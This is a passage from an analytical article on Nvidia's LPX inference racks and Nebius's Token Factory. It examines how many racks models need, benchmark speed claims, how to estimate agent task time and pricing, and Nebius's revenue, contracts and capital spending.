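Each of those racks could hold about an eighth of the layers. Because the data returns to the GPUs after every layer, the GPUs could send it on to the LPX rack that holds the next layer. If LPX handled all of decode instead, the data would pass directly from one LPX rack to the next. Nvidia put 64 optical links on each tray for this. They have less than a twentieth of the bandwidth inside a rack, but that should be enough because only the small lists of numbers move, not the weights. Either way, a given token uses one rack at a time, so an operator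 needs steady requests from other users to keep the other seven busy.

The model may also need more than eight racks. Patel and colleagues report that the LPU won't support NVFP4, Nvidia's format for half-byte numbers, until a later version, LP35. The first version might be able to store weights in another half-byte format and expand them as it calculates. If it can't, the model would need a full byte per parameter and almost sixteen racks.

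Speculative decoding needs far less hardware. The large model would stay on a Vera Rubin rack, where its 1,000 GB would take up about 5 percent of the memory, and only the draft model would run on LPX. A cloud company with one or two LPX racks could speed up a very large model this way, though by less than with all eight.

### An addition to GPU racks, starting with a few models

LPX delivers high output speed by using many chips for each model. Patel and colleagues argue that a system built only from LPUs can serve tokens very quickly but not economically at scale, because the weights soon fill the SRAM and leave little room for users' KV caches. After loading Gemma 4 31B, for example, one LPX rack would have space for nine 10 GB caches, compared with around 2,000 on an NVL72. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia put one LPX rack's total output on a 31-billion-parameter model at 11,000 tokens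 per second, enough for about three users at the benchmark speed.

LPUs can work without GPUs, and Groq ran a cloud on LPUs alone for years. But a company that already has Vera Rubin racks would gain little by moving prefill to LPUs, because prefill needs the large amounts of arithmetic and memory that GPUs provide. According to the Hot Chips talk, total efficiency also falls as LPUs take on more of the work. GPUs remain the better choice when many people share the machine and slower responses are acceptable. This is why Nvidia sells LPX as an extension of the NVL72, and why Nebius would still serve most of its tokens from GPUs.

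LPX does have a manufacturing advantage. The LPU needs no HBM, which is scarce, and Samsung makes the chip, whereas the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues conclude that Nvidia can build LPUs without making fewer GPUs.

Nebius hasn't explained why it will start with a subset of models, but the size of the SRAM is probably a large part of the reason. Using StorageReview's parameter counts for well-known open models, it is possible to estimate how many racks each would need for its FFN weights alone:

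| Model | FFN parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of FFN weights | LPX racks, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 115 billion | 0.5 | 57 GB | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 1 | 225 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 227 billion | 2 | 454 GB | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.02 trillion | 0.5 | 510 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 1 | 669 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.02 trillion | 1 | 1,020 GB | 8 |
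| GLM 5 | 738 billion | 2 | 1,476 GB | 12 |

StorageReview estimates that DeepSeek R1 needs "roughly five" racks, but its weights are slightly too large to fit in five. An operator could reduce some of these rack counts by storing the weights less precisely. Halving the precision of GLM 5's weights would let it fit in six racks, but might make its answers worse.

A GPU rack can hold several of these models at once and give more of its capacity to whichever is busiest. LPX is much less flexible. Loading all seven models would take 37 racks, and a rack earns no revenue while nobody is using the model it holds. The compiler also has to prepare a separate schedule for each model, and Nebius would want to test the results before charging for them. It would make sense to start with a few small, popular models. GPT-OSS 120B, whose family was on Token Factory from the beginning, is a more likely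 candidate than DeepSeek R1.

Customers who run their own modified models may have to wait longer. A fully retrained copy of an open model has different weights from the original, so it would need its own space in SRAM even if only one company used it.

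## Testing the speed claims and choosing workloads

The only independent speed measurement of LPX covers one model and one user at a time. Artificial Analysis, which measures how quickly cloud providers serve AI models, tested Gemma 4 31B on LPX in August and recorded a median of 3,431 output tokens per second. Nvidia and Nebius round this to 3,400. That is more than 20 times the speed of a fairly quick GPU endpoint, but few agents would finish their work 20 times sooner.

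### The Artificial Analysis test

According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests to a private, pre-release endpoint, one at a time, and took the median speed. Each prompt was about 100,000 tokens long, which a coding agent can reach by reading a few hundred files. With no other requests to serve, the hardware could give a single user its highest possible speed.

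Accounts of who ran the hardware differ. Nvidia says it set up the system in its own data centres, while Tom's Hardware says the endpoint ran "through Google Cloud". Both could be right if the requests passed through Google's cloud on their way to Nvidia's racks. Neither account mentions Nebius.

Artificial Analysis counted the tokens for every model and provider with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Models normally use different tokenizers, so this makes their speeds comparable. It also means the 3,431 tokens are not exactly the ones Gemma generated or a customer would pay for.

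Nvidia says that it and Artificial Analysis both checked the answers and found no loss of quality. The check matters because a provider can speed up a model by storing its weights less precisely, which can make its answers worse.

With prompts of 10,000 tokens, the median speed was 3,382 tokens per second, almost the same as with 100,000. This supports Nvidia's argument that LPX stays fast as an agent's context grows. Nvidia expects the speed to hold for several hundred thousand tokens, but the test stopped at 100,000, and Gemma accepts only about 262,000.

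The similarity of the two results also suggests that the figure excludes prefill. Processing ten times as much text takes longer, so the longer prompts should have given a clearly lower speed if timing had started when the request was sent. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defines output speed this way, as the tokens received per second after the first part of the answer arrives.

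A more recent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, defines speed differently, dividing the output tokens by the total time of the request, including the wait for the first token. This makes the measured speed much lower for short answers. At 3,400 tokens per second, an 800-token answer takes 0.24 seconds to write. If the first token took one second to arrive, the same machine would score about 650 tokens per second under the newer definition. A Nebius endpoint that was as fast as the August result could therefore appear five times slower.

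Nvidia also ran its own coding test, using the open-source benchmark SPEED-Bench. The median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at 5,520 or more. Nvidia is the only source for the 11,000 tokens per second it gave at Hot Chips as one rack's total output. Igor Arsovski, the Nvidia vice-president giving the talk, called that figure "self-reported". The coding result is encouraging for coding agents, but a buyer should give the most weight to the number that Nvidia did not produce itself.

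### The rival in the "4x" claim

Nvidia wrote in its press release that LPX offers agents "4x faster responsiveness" than "the nearest alternative platform", but did not name the platform. Nvidia's blog gives the same ratio for the Gemma test, and Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) identifies the runner-up as Cerebras, an American company that makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. ServeTheHome also concluded from Nvidia's talk that the unnamed rival was probably a Cerebras system. Pixel Magazine puts Cerebras at 882 tokens per second, and Tom's Hardware gives 870 for the next-fastest public endpoint. On these figures, LPX was 3.9 times as fast.

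However, Cerebras was serving other customers from a shared production endpoint, while Nvidia's private system handled one request at a time, so some of the speed gap may come from load. LPX may well be faster on equal terms, but this test can't show by how much. The comparison also doesn't account for how much hardware each company used.

The press release overstates the result further. Artificial Analysis measured how fast a model generates text, but "responsiveness for agents" also depends on prefill, queues and tools.

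### The "35x" projection

After the Gemma test result, Nebius's post cites Nvidia's projection that, for models with 2 trillion parameters, Vera Rubin with LPX will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of GB200 NVL72, a rack from Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs. Nvidia labels this figure "projected performance subject to change" and bases it on a hypothetical model, which it describes as a scaled-up version of GPT-OSS 120B.

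The projection is also for throughput per megawatt, the output a data centre gets from each megawatt of power, whereas the Gemma figure is the speed one user gets. A 35-fold rise would make fast tokens much cheaper for Nebius to produce, but it would not make an agent run 35 times as fast.

The ratio holds only at a particular output speed, which is 400 tokens per second per user according to the developer site daily.dev's summary of Nvidia's March post. As an invented example, suppose an old rack delivers 100,000 tokens per second in total when each user gets 50 per second, but only 1,000 when each user gets 400. A new rack that delivers 200,000 and 35,000 at those speeds would have twice the throughput at the lower speed and 35 times as much at the higher one. A comparison near the older machine's limit can therefore produce a very large ratio.

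LPX also doesn't account for all of the 35x gain, because the comparison replaces the GPUs as well. Nebius is installing Vera Rubin racks anyway, so it needs to know how much LPX adds to them. ServeTheHome reports a much smaller gain from that addition, of up to five times at the highest output speeds. Nvidia has also published a gain of up to 30 times per megawatt for Vera Rubin NVL72 over GB300 NVL72. That result is easy to confuse with the 35x, but it involves a different baseline, a DeepSeek model and a speed of 160 tokens per second per user.

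### Load, waiting time and Nebius's own endpoint

Token Factory customers will probably share LPX with one another, and neither headline figure shows how fast Gemma would run for each of them. Artificial Analysis may eventually measure this. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it now tests every workload, including multi-turn agent tasks, under concurrent load every six hours. Those tests would be harder than the one in August, so a lower speed for an LPX endpoint would not necessarily mean that Nebius had set it up badly.

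The time to the first token is missing as well, and it matters more as decode gets faster. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, a comparison of 11 providers, Google's service ran at 36 tokens per second and took 63 seconds to reason about a question and write a 500-token answer, including one second before the first token. SambaNova, another company with its own AI chips, was the fastest at around 500 tokens per second and took 7.5 seconds, including 3.4 seconds before the first token. Faster decode could therefore save Google's customers about a minute, but SambaNova's customers only about four seconds at most.

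Nebius is not among the 11 providers or the ten in the newer comparison, so Artificial Analysis offers no baseline for Gemma on Token Factory, with or without LPX. Nebius has not announced a price for LPX either, which means a team considering it has to do most of the evaluation itself.

### Checking the model

A team should first check that LPX supports the model its agent uses, since Nebius will start with a subset of models. It should also check the model's numerical format, because two endpoints with the same model name may give slightly different answers if their formats differ. In the comparison of 11 providers, for example, Modular serves Gemma in a 4-bit format and SiliconFlow in an 8-bit one.

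The context limit may also differ. Most providers let Gemma read about 262,000 tokens, but two of the fastest, SambaNova and Cerebras, limit it to 131,000 (the Cerebras figure comes from the catalogue of Sim, a tool for building agents). If Nebius sets a similar limit to save memory on LPX, a long-running agent could exceed it halfway through a task. Its software would then have to shorten the context or move the task back to GPUs.

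### Measuring where the time goes

The next step is to measure how the task's time divides among prefill, decode and tools. The agent's software can record when it sends each request, when the first and last tokens arrive, and when each tool starts and finishes. The time from the request to the first token includes network delay, any queueing and prefill, and the time from the first token to the last is decode.

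Reasoning models can make this measurement misleading. Some services hide the reasoning text, so the first visible token may arrive long after decode began. In the Google example, a log covering only the visible answer would show 49 seconds of waiting and 14 seconds of writing, although 48 of the 49 seconds were decode. A developer might wrongly blame prefill and dismiss LPX. The usage record returned with each answer often includes a count of reasoning tokens, and dividing that count by the output speed gives a rough estimate of the hidden decode time.

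Averages can also be misleading, because an agent may write long plans in its first few calls and short commands after that. The team should add up the times over whole tasks, preferably a few dozen.

### Estimating the gain

Once the team has these measurements, the arithmetic is simple:

Task time = number of calls × (output tokens per call ÷ output speed + other seconds per call)

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls and writes 800 tokens in each, for a total of 32,000 tokens. Prefill and tools take 4 seconds per call, or 160 seconds in total.

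| Output speed (tokens per second) | Decode | Prefill and tools | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 533 s | 160 s | 693 s |
| 150 | 213 s | 160 s | 373 s |
| 870 | 37 s | 160 s | 197 s |
| 3,400 | 9 s | 160 s | 169 s |

Moving from 150 to 3,400 tokens per second makes decode 23 times faster but the whole task only 2.2 times faster, saving the agent about 204 seconds. Even if decode took no time, the task would still take 160 seconds, so no chip could make it more than 2.3 times faster without also reducing the time spent on prefill or tools.

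Nvidia says that LPX cuts coding tasks from hours to minutes. In this example, the task drops from about six minutes to about three. If it started from the slower speed of around 60 tokens per second, which Nvidia gives for today's most popular agent tools, the task would become about four times faster.

The table also shows that the claimed "4x" speedup saves less time when the starting service is already fast. Going from 150 to 870 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Cerebras in the August comparison, saves 177 seconds, while going from 870 to 3,400 saves another 27. A team that already uses a very fast service therefore has much less to gain from LPX than one that uses ordinary GPU endpoints. Services in this range already exist for other models. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI reported in February that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was running at over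 1,200 tokens per second.

The overall speedup depends mostly on the share of the task's time spent on decode, which is 57 percent in the example at 150 tokens per second. If that share were 20 percent, the same increase in decode speed would make the task only 1.2 times faster. At 95 percent, it would make the task about 11 times faster. The best candidates are therefore agents that write or reason a lot between quick tool calls. Agents that mostly wait for something else would benefit least.

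Suppose the agent in the example also runs a 26-second test suite after every call, which raises the time for prefill and tools to 30 seconds per call. The task takes 1,413 seconds at 150 tokens per second and 1,209 at 3,400. The agent saves the same 204 seconds, but the user still waits 20 minutes and may not notice the difference. In the logs, output speed would jump after the switch, while task time would fall by only a seventh. The developer would do better to make the tests faster or run only those that the latest edit could affect.

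### Running a trial under load

The estimate assumes the endpoint runs at its best speed all day. A trial should therefore run the team's own tasks on both the ordinary and LPX endpoints, with as many simultaneous agents as the team expects in its busiest hour.

A team can copy Artificial Analysis's system load test on a smaller scale. The test starts with one request at a time, goes to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concurrent requests, and then adds 64 at a time until total throughput stops rising. At each level it records the output speed of each request, the time to a complete answer and the share of requests that get a response. Each request has only 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and most agents' prompts are far longer. Recorded sessions make a better test. AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark behind Nvidia's 30x figure, replays coding sessions with their reasoning and tool use. A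 team on a serverless endpoint should also repeat the trial at different times of day, because it can't control how busy the other customers are.

Queues are the main danger. If each of the 40 calls in the example waited 5 seconds for a place on the LPX endpoint, the total delay would be 200 seconds, which would cancel almost the whole saving. A team that measures only output speed could miss this, because output may still be fast once each request starts. Queuing would show up as a time to first token that rises at busy hours while output speed stays the same. If output speed falls instead, the operator is probably putting more users on the same chips. A dedicated endpoint would help with both problems, if Nebius offers one for LPX and the team has enough traffic to justify it.

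Failed requests also matter more in a long chain of calls. In the newer Gemma comparison, most providers had error rates below 1 percent, but three had rates around 3 percent. If 3 percent of calls fail independently, an agent that makes 40 calls has about a 70 percent chance of at least one failure. The software can usually retry, but a request that times out after 30 seconds would use up much of the time LPX saves. Teams should measure the slowest tasks as well as the typical ones, since users tend to remember the slow ones.

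### Comparing the price

If Nebius charged $10 more per million output tokens on LPX than on its ordinary endpoint for the same model, the 32,000 tokens in the example would cost an extra $0.32. The task would finish about 204 seconds sooner, so the customer would be paying $5.65 for each hour of waiting avoided. That is well worth paying when a well-paid programmer is waiting for the agent to finish, but not when the agent works overnight.

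Current prices for fast inference vary so widely that $10 could be high or low, though for Gemma it would be very high. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* gives median prices of $0.17 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, with reasoning turned off. Sim's catalogue lists Cerebras at $0.99 and $1.49. Doubleword charges $0.35 per million output tokens in real time and $0.18 on its cheapest tier, for customers who can wait.

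Speed premiums are much bigger for larger models. Willison reported that in February 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6. When Nvidia projected the revenue from LPX, it assumed prices for a hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model of $6 per million tokens for a "high" tier, $45 for "premium" and $150 for "ultra". The two upper tiers also come with a longer context, so the customer would be paying for more than speed.

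| Comparison | Ordinary price per million output tokens | Fast price | Extra cost for 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B: median provider and Cerebras | $0.40 | $1.49 | $0.03 |
| Nvidia's assumed "high" and "premium" tiers | $6 | $45 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: normal and fast mode | $25 | $150 | $4.00 |
| Nvidia's assumed "high" and "ultra" tiers | $6 | $150 | $4.61 |

The Anthropic and Cerebras prices are real, while Nvidia's tiers are assumptions about what customers might pay. Nebius doesn't have to follow any of them. For a small open model like Gemma, it would probably struggle to charge $10 more when Cerebras charges about $1 more, unless many customers badly want to save the last 27 seconds. For a Token Factory customer, the premium that matters is the difference between Nebius's LPX and ordinary prices for the same model.

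These calculations cover only output tokens, and agents read far more than they write. If each of the 40 calls reads 60,000 tokens, as in the middle of the web-shop task, the agent reads 2.4 million tokens. This input costs about $0.41 at the median Gemma price and $2.38 at the Cerebras price. The extra $1.97 is more than 50 times the extra cost of the output. A $10 premium on input as well as output would add $24.32 to the task instead of $0.32.

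Discounts for cached input reduce this cost, since most of an agent's prompt repeats the previous one, but input can still cost more than output. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated the cost of a request to Claude Opus 5 with 100,000 tokens of cached input, 1,000 of new input and 1,000 of output. The total was about $0.081, of which output was $0.025. A developer comparing LPX with an ordinary endpoint therefore needs the prices of new input, cached input and output. A trial will show the cost of a completed task directly.

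### Choosing a weaker model for its speed

Small models are the easiest to fit on LPX, so a team whose usual model isn't available there may be tempted to switch to one that is. Speed records can encourage such a switch. In February the Canadian startup Taalas was serving Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second, five times the LPX result for Gemma, but that Llama model is about a quarter of Gemma's size and nearly two years older.

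Gemma 4 31B is a modest model by current standards. It scores 4 on the latest version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, knowledge, reasoning and office work, while the median for open models of similar size is 11. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Gemma 4 31B*, which uses an earlier version of the index with higher scores, gives Gemma a score of 19 and the much larger Grok 4.6 a score of 44. Gemma may still be good at sorting support requests or making routine edits, but these scores don't support using it for difficult programming.

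A weaker model can lose the time it gains from faster hardware if it has to repeat failed tasks. Suppose a larger model completes the example task reliably in 373 seconds at 150 tokens per second, while a smaller one on LPX takes 169 seconds but succeeds only half the time. If the agent starts again after each failure, the smaller model will need two attempts on average, or 339 seconds. That saves only 34 seconds, and it assumes the software detects every failure immediately. If a person has to find the mistake, the smaller model is almost certainly slower.

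The first signs that a smaller model is performing worse are usually more calls per task, more failed tests and more rejected edits, even while output speed looks excellent. A team can check for this by running the smaller and larger models on the same tasks and comparing the time and cost per accepted task, including failed attempts. If the smaller model does worse, the team can still use it on LPX for the simple steps and keep the larger one on GPUs for the rest.

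## What the service could add to Nebius's growth

Nebius expects revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion in 2027, about four times its forecast for 2026. An LPX service with revenue of $100 million a year would make up less than 1 percent of the 2027 total. LPX could still raise profit margins and attract new kinds of customer, but Nebius's growth over the next year depends mostly on how quickly it can finish data centres and how it pays for them.

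### Results and forecasts

Nebius's revenue rose 68 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $582.3 million | $980.8 million |
| AI cloud revenue | $575 million | $974 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $236.2 million | $465.8 million |
| Capital spending | $5.7 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Cash at the end of the quarter | $8.0 billion | $7.4 billion |
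| Contract backlog | $37.5 billion | $38.7 billion |

The second-quarter figures come mainly from the company's press release, in StorageNewsletter's *Nebius* (2026), and a machine-translated transcript of the August earnings call, Zhitong Finance's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. Most of the third-quarter figures come from ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) and 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026).

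The contract backlog is revenue that customers have committed to and Nebius has yet to earn. It equals about three years of revenue at the rate Nebius forecasts for 2027. It grew by only $1.2 billion in the third quarter, although Nebius says it has signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the quarter began. Adding back the revenue earned that quarter brings the new business to little more than $2 billion. Most of the new contracts probably came after 30 September or don't yet meet the accounting rules for backlog.

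Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some one-off items. It makes a cloud company look healthier than it is because it excludes depreciation, which is how the cost of GPUs is recorded as an expense. With depreciation included, Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million in the third quarter. It then paid $112.5 million in interest, took a one-off charge of $49.5 million on bonds that holders exchanged for shares, and ended with a net loss of $37.5 million from continuing operations.

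Nebius also raised its 2026 capital spending forecast from a range of $20–25 billion to about $27 billion. It had spent $15.4 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies another $11.6 billion in the fourth quarter, more than the cash it then held. For 2027 it plans to spend $40–45 billion, over three times its expected revenue. It aims to break even before tax in the last quarter of that year, assuming its computing equipment lasts five years. Five years may be optimistic for LPX, since Nvidia is already preparing a later version of the LPU.

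### The run-rate target

In November 2025, Nebius set a target of $7 billion to $9 billion in run-rate revenue by the end of 2026, and it repeated the target in August. Nebius calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying the last month's revenue by twelve. Its run-rate revenue was $3 billion in June.

ServerNews and 金融界 cover the new forecasts in detail, but neither reports that Nebius confirmed or withdrew the target in November. The new revenue forecast makes the target look unachievable. Nebius now expects 2026 revenue to be at the low end of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion, and revenue for the first nine months was $1.96 billion. A total of $3.0 billion would mean about $1.04 billion in the fourth quarter.

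To reach even $7 billion, Nebius would need revenue of $583 million in December alone. That would leave about $455 million for October and November together, or $228 million a month, compared with an average of $327 million a month in the third quarter. Monthly revenue would have to fall by almost a third and then more than double in December. More likely, some of the capacity behind the target won't be generating revenue by then.

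### Three kinds of contract

In the August call Nebius's chief executive, Arkady Volozh, described three ways in which the company sells computing power.

Nebius's core business is contracts of one to three years with AI companies. In the second quarter it signed four large ones, worth more than $1 billion each on average, with the AI developers Reflection and Cohere, another American AI laboratory and a quantitative trading firm. These contracts bring in $20 million to $25 million a year for each megawatt of power. According to Euronext, they start late in the fourth quarter, so they will add much more to revenue in 2027 than in 2026.

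The price has since risen. ServerNews reports that third-quarter deals brought in more than $25 million per megawatt and that the payback period fell from 22 months to 19. Nebius calculates payback from revenue, so 19 months at $25 million a year suggests an investment of roughly $40 million per megawatt. This fits Nebius's plan to add more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in 2027 for $40 billion to $45 billion. The true payback is longer, because revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and interest.

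Nebius also sells capacity for up to six months at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt, and sometimes more. This is presumably an annual rate, in which case a six-month contract would bring in half as much. These buyers need a large cluster by a particular date, for instance to finish training a model before its release. In its first auction, which was for a longer contract, Nebius sold a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs for 15 percent more than it had ever charged for them.

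The largest contracts are long-term deals with companies with investment-grade credit ratings. S&P Global (2026) puts Meta's at up to $27 billion over five years, and SiliconANGLE puts Meta's and Microsoft's together at up to $46.4 billion. Volozh didn't give a price per megawatt for these. Their main attraction is that Nebius can borrow against them, because lenders trust the customers to pay. In July it raised $775 million this way, at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for dollar loans.

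Customers also finance Nebius directly by paying in advance. Prepayments covered 50 to 60 percent of the investment Nebius needed to serve its large AI cloud deals in the second quarter, and more than 100 percent on qualifying deals in the third. For example, if a customer took one megawatt for three years at $25 million a year, and Nebius needed $40 million to build it, a $40 million prepayment would cover the whole investment. The remaining $35 million would arrive over the life of the contract.

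Nebius expects about $10 billion in prepayments for 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion for 2027. Prepayments reduce its borrowing, but Nebius then owes computing power for money it may already have spent.

### Renting out capacity and selling tokens

A customer that rents a cluster pays the agreed rate even when its GPUs are idle at night. On a serverless endpoint, Nebius bears the cost of idle hardware but keeps the benefit when its software improves. If the same racks produce twice as many tokens and customers buy them all at the same price, revenue per megawatt doubles, whereas under a rental contract it wouldn't change. A dedicated endpoint is closer to renting.

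Nebius includes Token Factory's revenue in the AI cloud's $974 million and doesn't report it separately in these results. In August its finance chief, Dado Alonso, named Token Factory as one cause of higher revenue and margins, along with recent acquisitions and the "asset-light" business, in which partners pay for a data centre and Nebius supplies the software. Alonso didn't say how much each contributed.

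One clue to the service's scale comes from the launch of Token Factory in November 2025, when Nebius quoted a customer whose workload had reached 200 billion tokens a day. At $0.40 per million tokens, the median price of output from Gemma 4 31B, that daily volume would bring in about $29 million a year. The real amount could be much higher or lower, because 200 billion was a peak, the customer may have used other models, and most of the tokens were probably input. Still, the estimate shows that a very large number of tokens can produce fairly modest revenue.

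### What a megawatt of LPX would have to earn

Nebius could rent out a megawatt for $25 million a year, so an LPX service has to bring in about that much from the same power to be worth offering on revenue alone. The megawatt has to supply the LPX racks, their share of the Vera Rubin racks and the cooling. At an assumed price of $3 per million output tokens, the calculation is:

$25 million ÷ $3 per million tokens = 8.33 trillion tokens a year

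8.33 trillion tokens ÷ 31.5 million seconds = about 264,000 tokens per second

At the benchmark speed of 3,400 tokens per second, this equals about 78 continuous streams. Keeping them all busy would require many more than 78 customers. The coding agent in the earlier example spends only about 9 of its 169 seconds receiving tokens and the rest on prefill and tools, so it would take around 1,400 such agents working around the clock.

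The required capacity changes in inverse proportion to both the price and the share of capacity that Nebius sells (utilisation). This table gives the tokens per second that one megawatt would have to be able to produce:

| Price per million output tokens | 100% sold | 50% sold | 25% sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 (median price for Gemma) | 1,982,000 | 3,964,000 | 7,927,000 |
| $1.49 (Cerebras's price for Gemma) | 532,000 | 1,064,000 | 2,128,000 |
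| $3 | 264,000 | 528,000 | 1,057,000 |
| $6 (Nvidia's "high" tier) | 132,000 | 264,000 | 528,000 |
| $45 (Nvidia's "premium" tier) | 17,600 | 35,200 | 70,500 |
| $150 (Nvidia's "ultra" tier) | 5,300 | 10,600 | 21,100 |

A fast service can't realistically sell all its capacity. Customers pay for LPX to avoid waiting, and they would have to queue if it had no spare capacity. Demand also falls at night and at weekends unless customers are spread across time zones. The columns for 50 and 25 percent are therefore more useful than the first.

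#### A small model such as Gemma

At Nvidia's figure of 11,000 tokens per second for one LPX rack, producing 264,000 tokens per second would take 24 racks. If they shared one megawatt, each could use at most about 42 kilowatts, including power for cooling, networking and the Vera Rubin racks. That is roughly 160 watts per LPU, which looks far too low for liquid-cooled hardware of this kind.

Suppose instead that each LPX rack and its supporting equipment used 150 kilowatts, a figure chosen only for illustration. One megawatt would power between six and seven racks, which would produce about 73,000 tokens per second. Even if it sold every token, Nebius would have to charge almost $11 per million to match the rental income, about seven times what Cerebras charges. Counting output alone, serving Gemma on LPX would almost certainly earn less than renting out the power.

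Charging for input could change this result. The agent in the example reads 2.4 million tokens and writes 32,000. If Nebius charged $0.50 per million for input and $3 for output, the task would bring in about $1.30, only 10 cents of it from output. One megawatt would then need to produce about 19,600 output tokens per second instead of 264,000. But it would also have to handle almost 1.5 million input tokens per second, and discounts for cached text would remove much of the extra income. The Vera Rubin GPUs do the prefill anyway, so Nebius could earn most of that income without LPX and should credit LPX only with what customers pay above the ordinary price.

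#### A large model at Nvidia's prices

The result is much better at the prices Nvidia assumes for a 2-trillion-parameter model. At 400 tokens per second for each user, matching $25 million a year would take 44 continuous streams at $45 per million tokens, or 13 at $150. If Nebius can sell LPX tokens at close to these prices, it could earn more than it would from renting, even with half the LPX capacity idle.

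The prices are the weak point in this argument. Anthropic has charged $150 for its fast mode, but customers could get that model only from Anthropic or its partners. Token Factory serves open models, which any cloud company with suitable hardware can offer, and competition usually keeps their prices down. Nebius would also need at least eight LPX racks to serve a model of this size to even one customer. If those racks and their GPUs used 1.5 megawatts, Nebius would need 66 streams running at all times at $45 to match the rental income.

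Small models are the easiest for Nebius to launch with, but they sell for very little. Nebius might be able to charge a high price for large models, but it would have to commit far more hardware before it knew whether customers would pay.

The rental income that LPX has to beat is also rising. A six-month contract at $45 million per megawatt raises the target, at $3 per million tokens, from 264,000 tokens per second to 476,000. However, short contracts are only a small part of Nebius's business, and such prices may not last. If rents fall while demand for agents keeps growing, LPX will look better than it does in these calculations.

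### The case for a larger inference business

Nebius sees inference as a way to earn more from each megawatt. *Nebius Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Show AI Cloud Capacity Scaling* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists Token Factory as one of management's three growth priorities, along with data centres Nebius owns and new American sites. In August, Alonso said inference services would provide a growing share of revenue and raise margins.

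The group's adjusted EBITDA margin rose from 32 percent in the first quarter to 41 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third. But Nebius was also filling its data centres and charging higher prices, so we can't tell from the rise how much Token Factory contributed. The margin would overstate the profitability of LPX in particular, because it excludes depreciation, where the cost of buying the racks would appear. A rack that sold few tokens at a high price could therefore improve the margin while earning too little to pay for itself.

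The argument that the service could broaden Nebius's customer base is stronger. Nebius has over $40 billion in commitments from a small number of investment-grade clients, and losing one would hurt it badly. Token Factory lets developers start with a small bill and spend more as their use grows. Nebius is already attracting customers beyond the big technology companies and AI laboratories. Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake signed their first multi-year agreements with it around the third quarter. These software companies have many business customers of their own, which makes them plausible buyers of fast inference, though there is no sign that they chose Nebius for LPX.

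Token Factory can also sell more to companies that already rent GPUs from Nebius. Marc Boroditsky, the chief revenue officer, said in August that one of the four customers with billion-dollar contracts was looking at Token Factory. A company that trains a model on Nebius's machines has a reason to run it there afterwards. LPX would give such a customer another option if Nebius accepted custom models on it.

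Better open models also help Nebius grow. According to Roman Chernin, the chief commercial officer, companies are paying more attention to the cost of tokens and want models they can adapt to their own data. He said Token Factory had added several new open models in four weeks, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. These come from families of very large models, which need several LPX racks each. Demand for the best open models therefore helps Token Factory immediately, but LPX may run them late or only through speculative decoding.

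### LPX beside the large contracts

Meta's contract averages up to $5.4 billion a year. To earn that much at $25 million per megawatt, an LPX service would need 216 megawatts, about a quarter of the data-centre power Nebius expected to have connected by the end of 2026. Neither company's announcement suggests an LPX installation of that size.

Even a successful service would add less to Nebius's growth than its own revenue, because Nebius could have rented out the same power. If Nebius gave LPX and the supporting GPUs 20 megawatts and earned $35 million per megawatt, the service would bring in $700 million. Renting out that power at $25 million per megawatt would bring in $500 million, so the gain would be $200 million, or 1.6 percent of expected 2027 revenue. If the service earned only $15 million per megawatt, it would bring in $200 million less than renting out the power.

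Nebius said in August that it had sold out its existing capacity and could already sell everything planned for 2027 on the terms of its recent large contracts. It therefore has other buyers for any power it gives to LPX, so scarce power is a reason to use LPX only if LPX earns more per megawatt.

The capital LPX requires may be harder to justify than the power it uses. A customer with a three-year contract can prepay for the hardware, but a developer buying tokens by the million usually won't. Unless a large user reserves dedicated LPX capacity, Nebius will have to pay for the racks with its own cash, loans or new shares, and then find users. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the return because they don't know the price of a rack.

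A small installation could still be sensible because it would let Nebius find out what customers will pay for speed before it commits much money. Nebius already holds back some capacity for short contracts and auctions, partly to learn about prices, and it could use a few LPX racks to do the same for fast tokens.

Any meaningful revenue from LPX would come in 2027 or later, because LPX depends on Vera Rubin racks. In August, Andrey Korolenko, Nebius's chief product and infrastructure officer, expected the company to start deploying Vera Rubin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and to continue throughout 2027.

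### Delayed data centres

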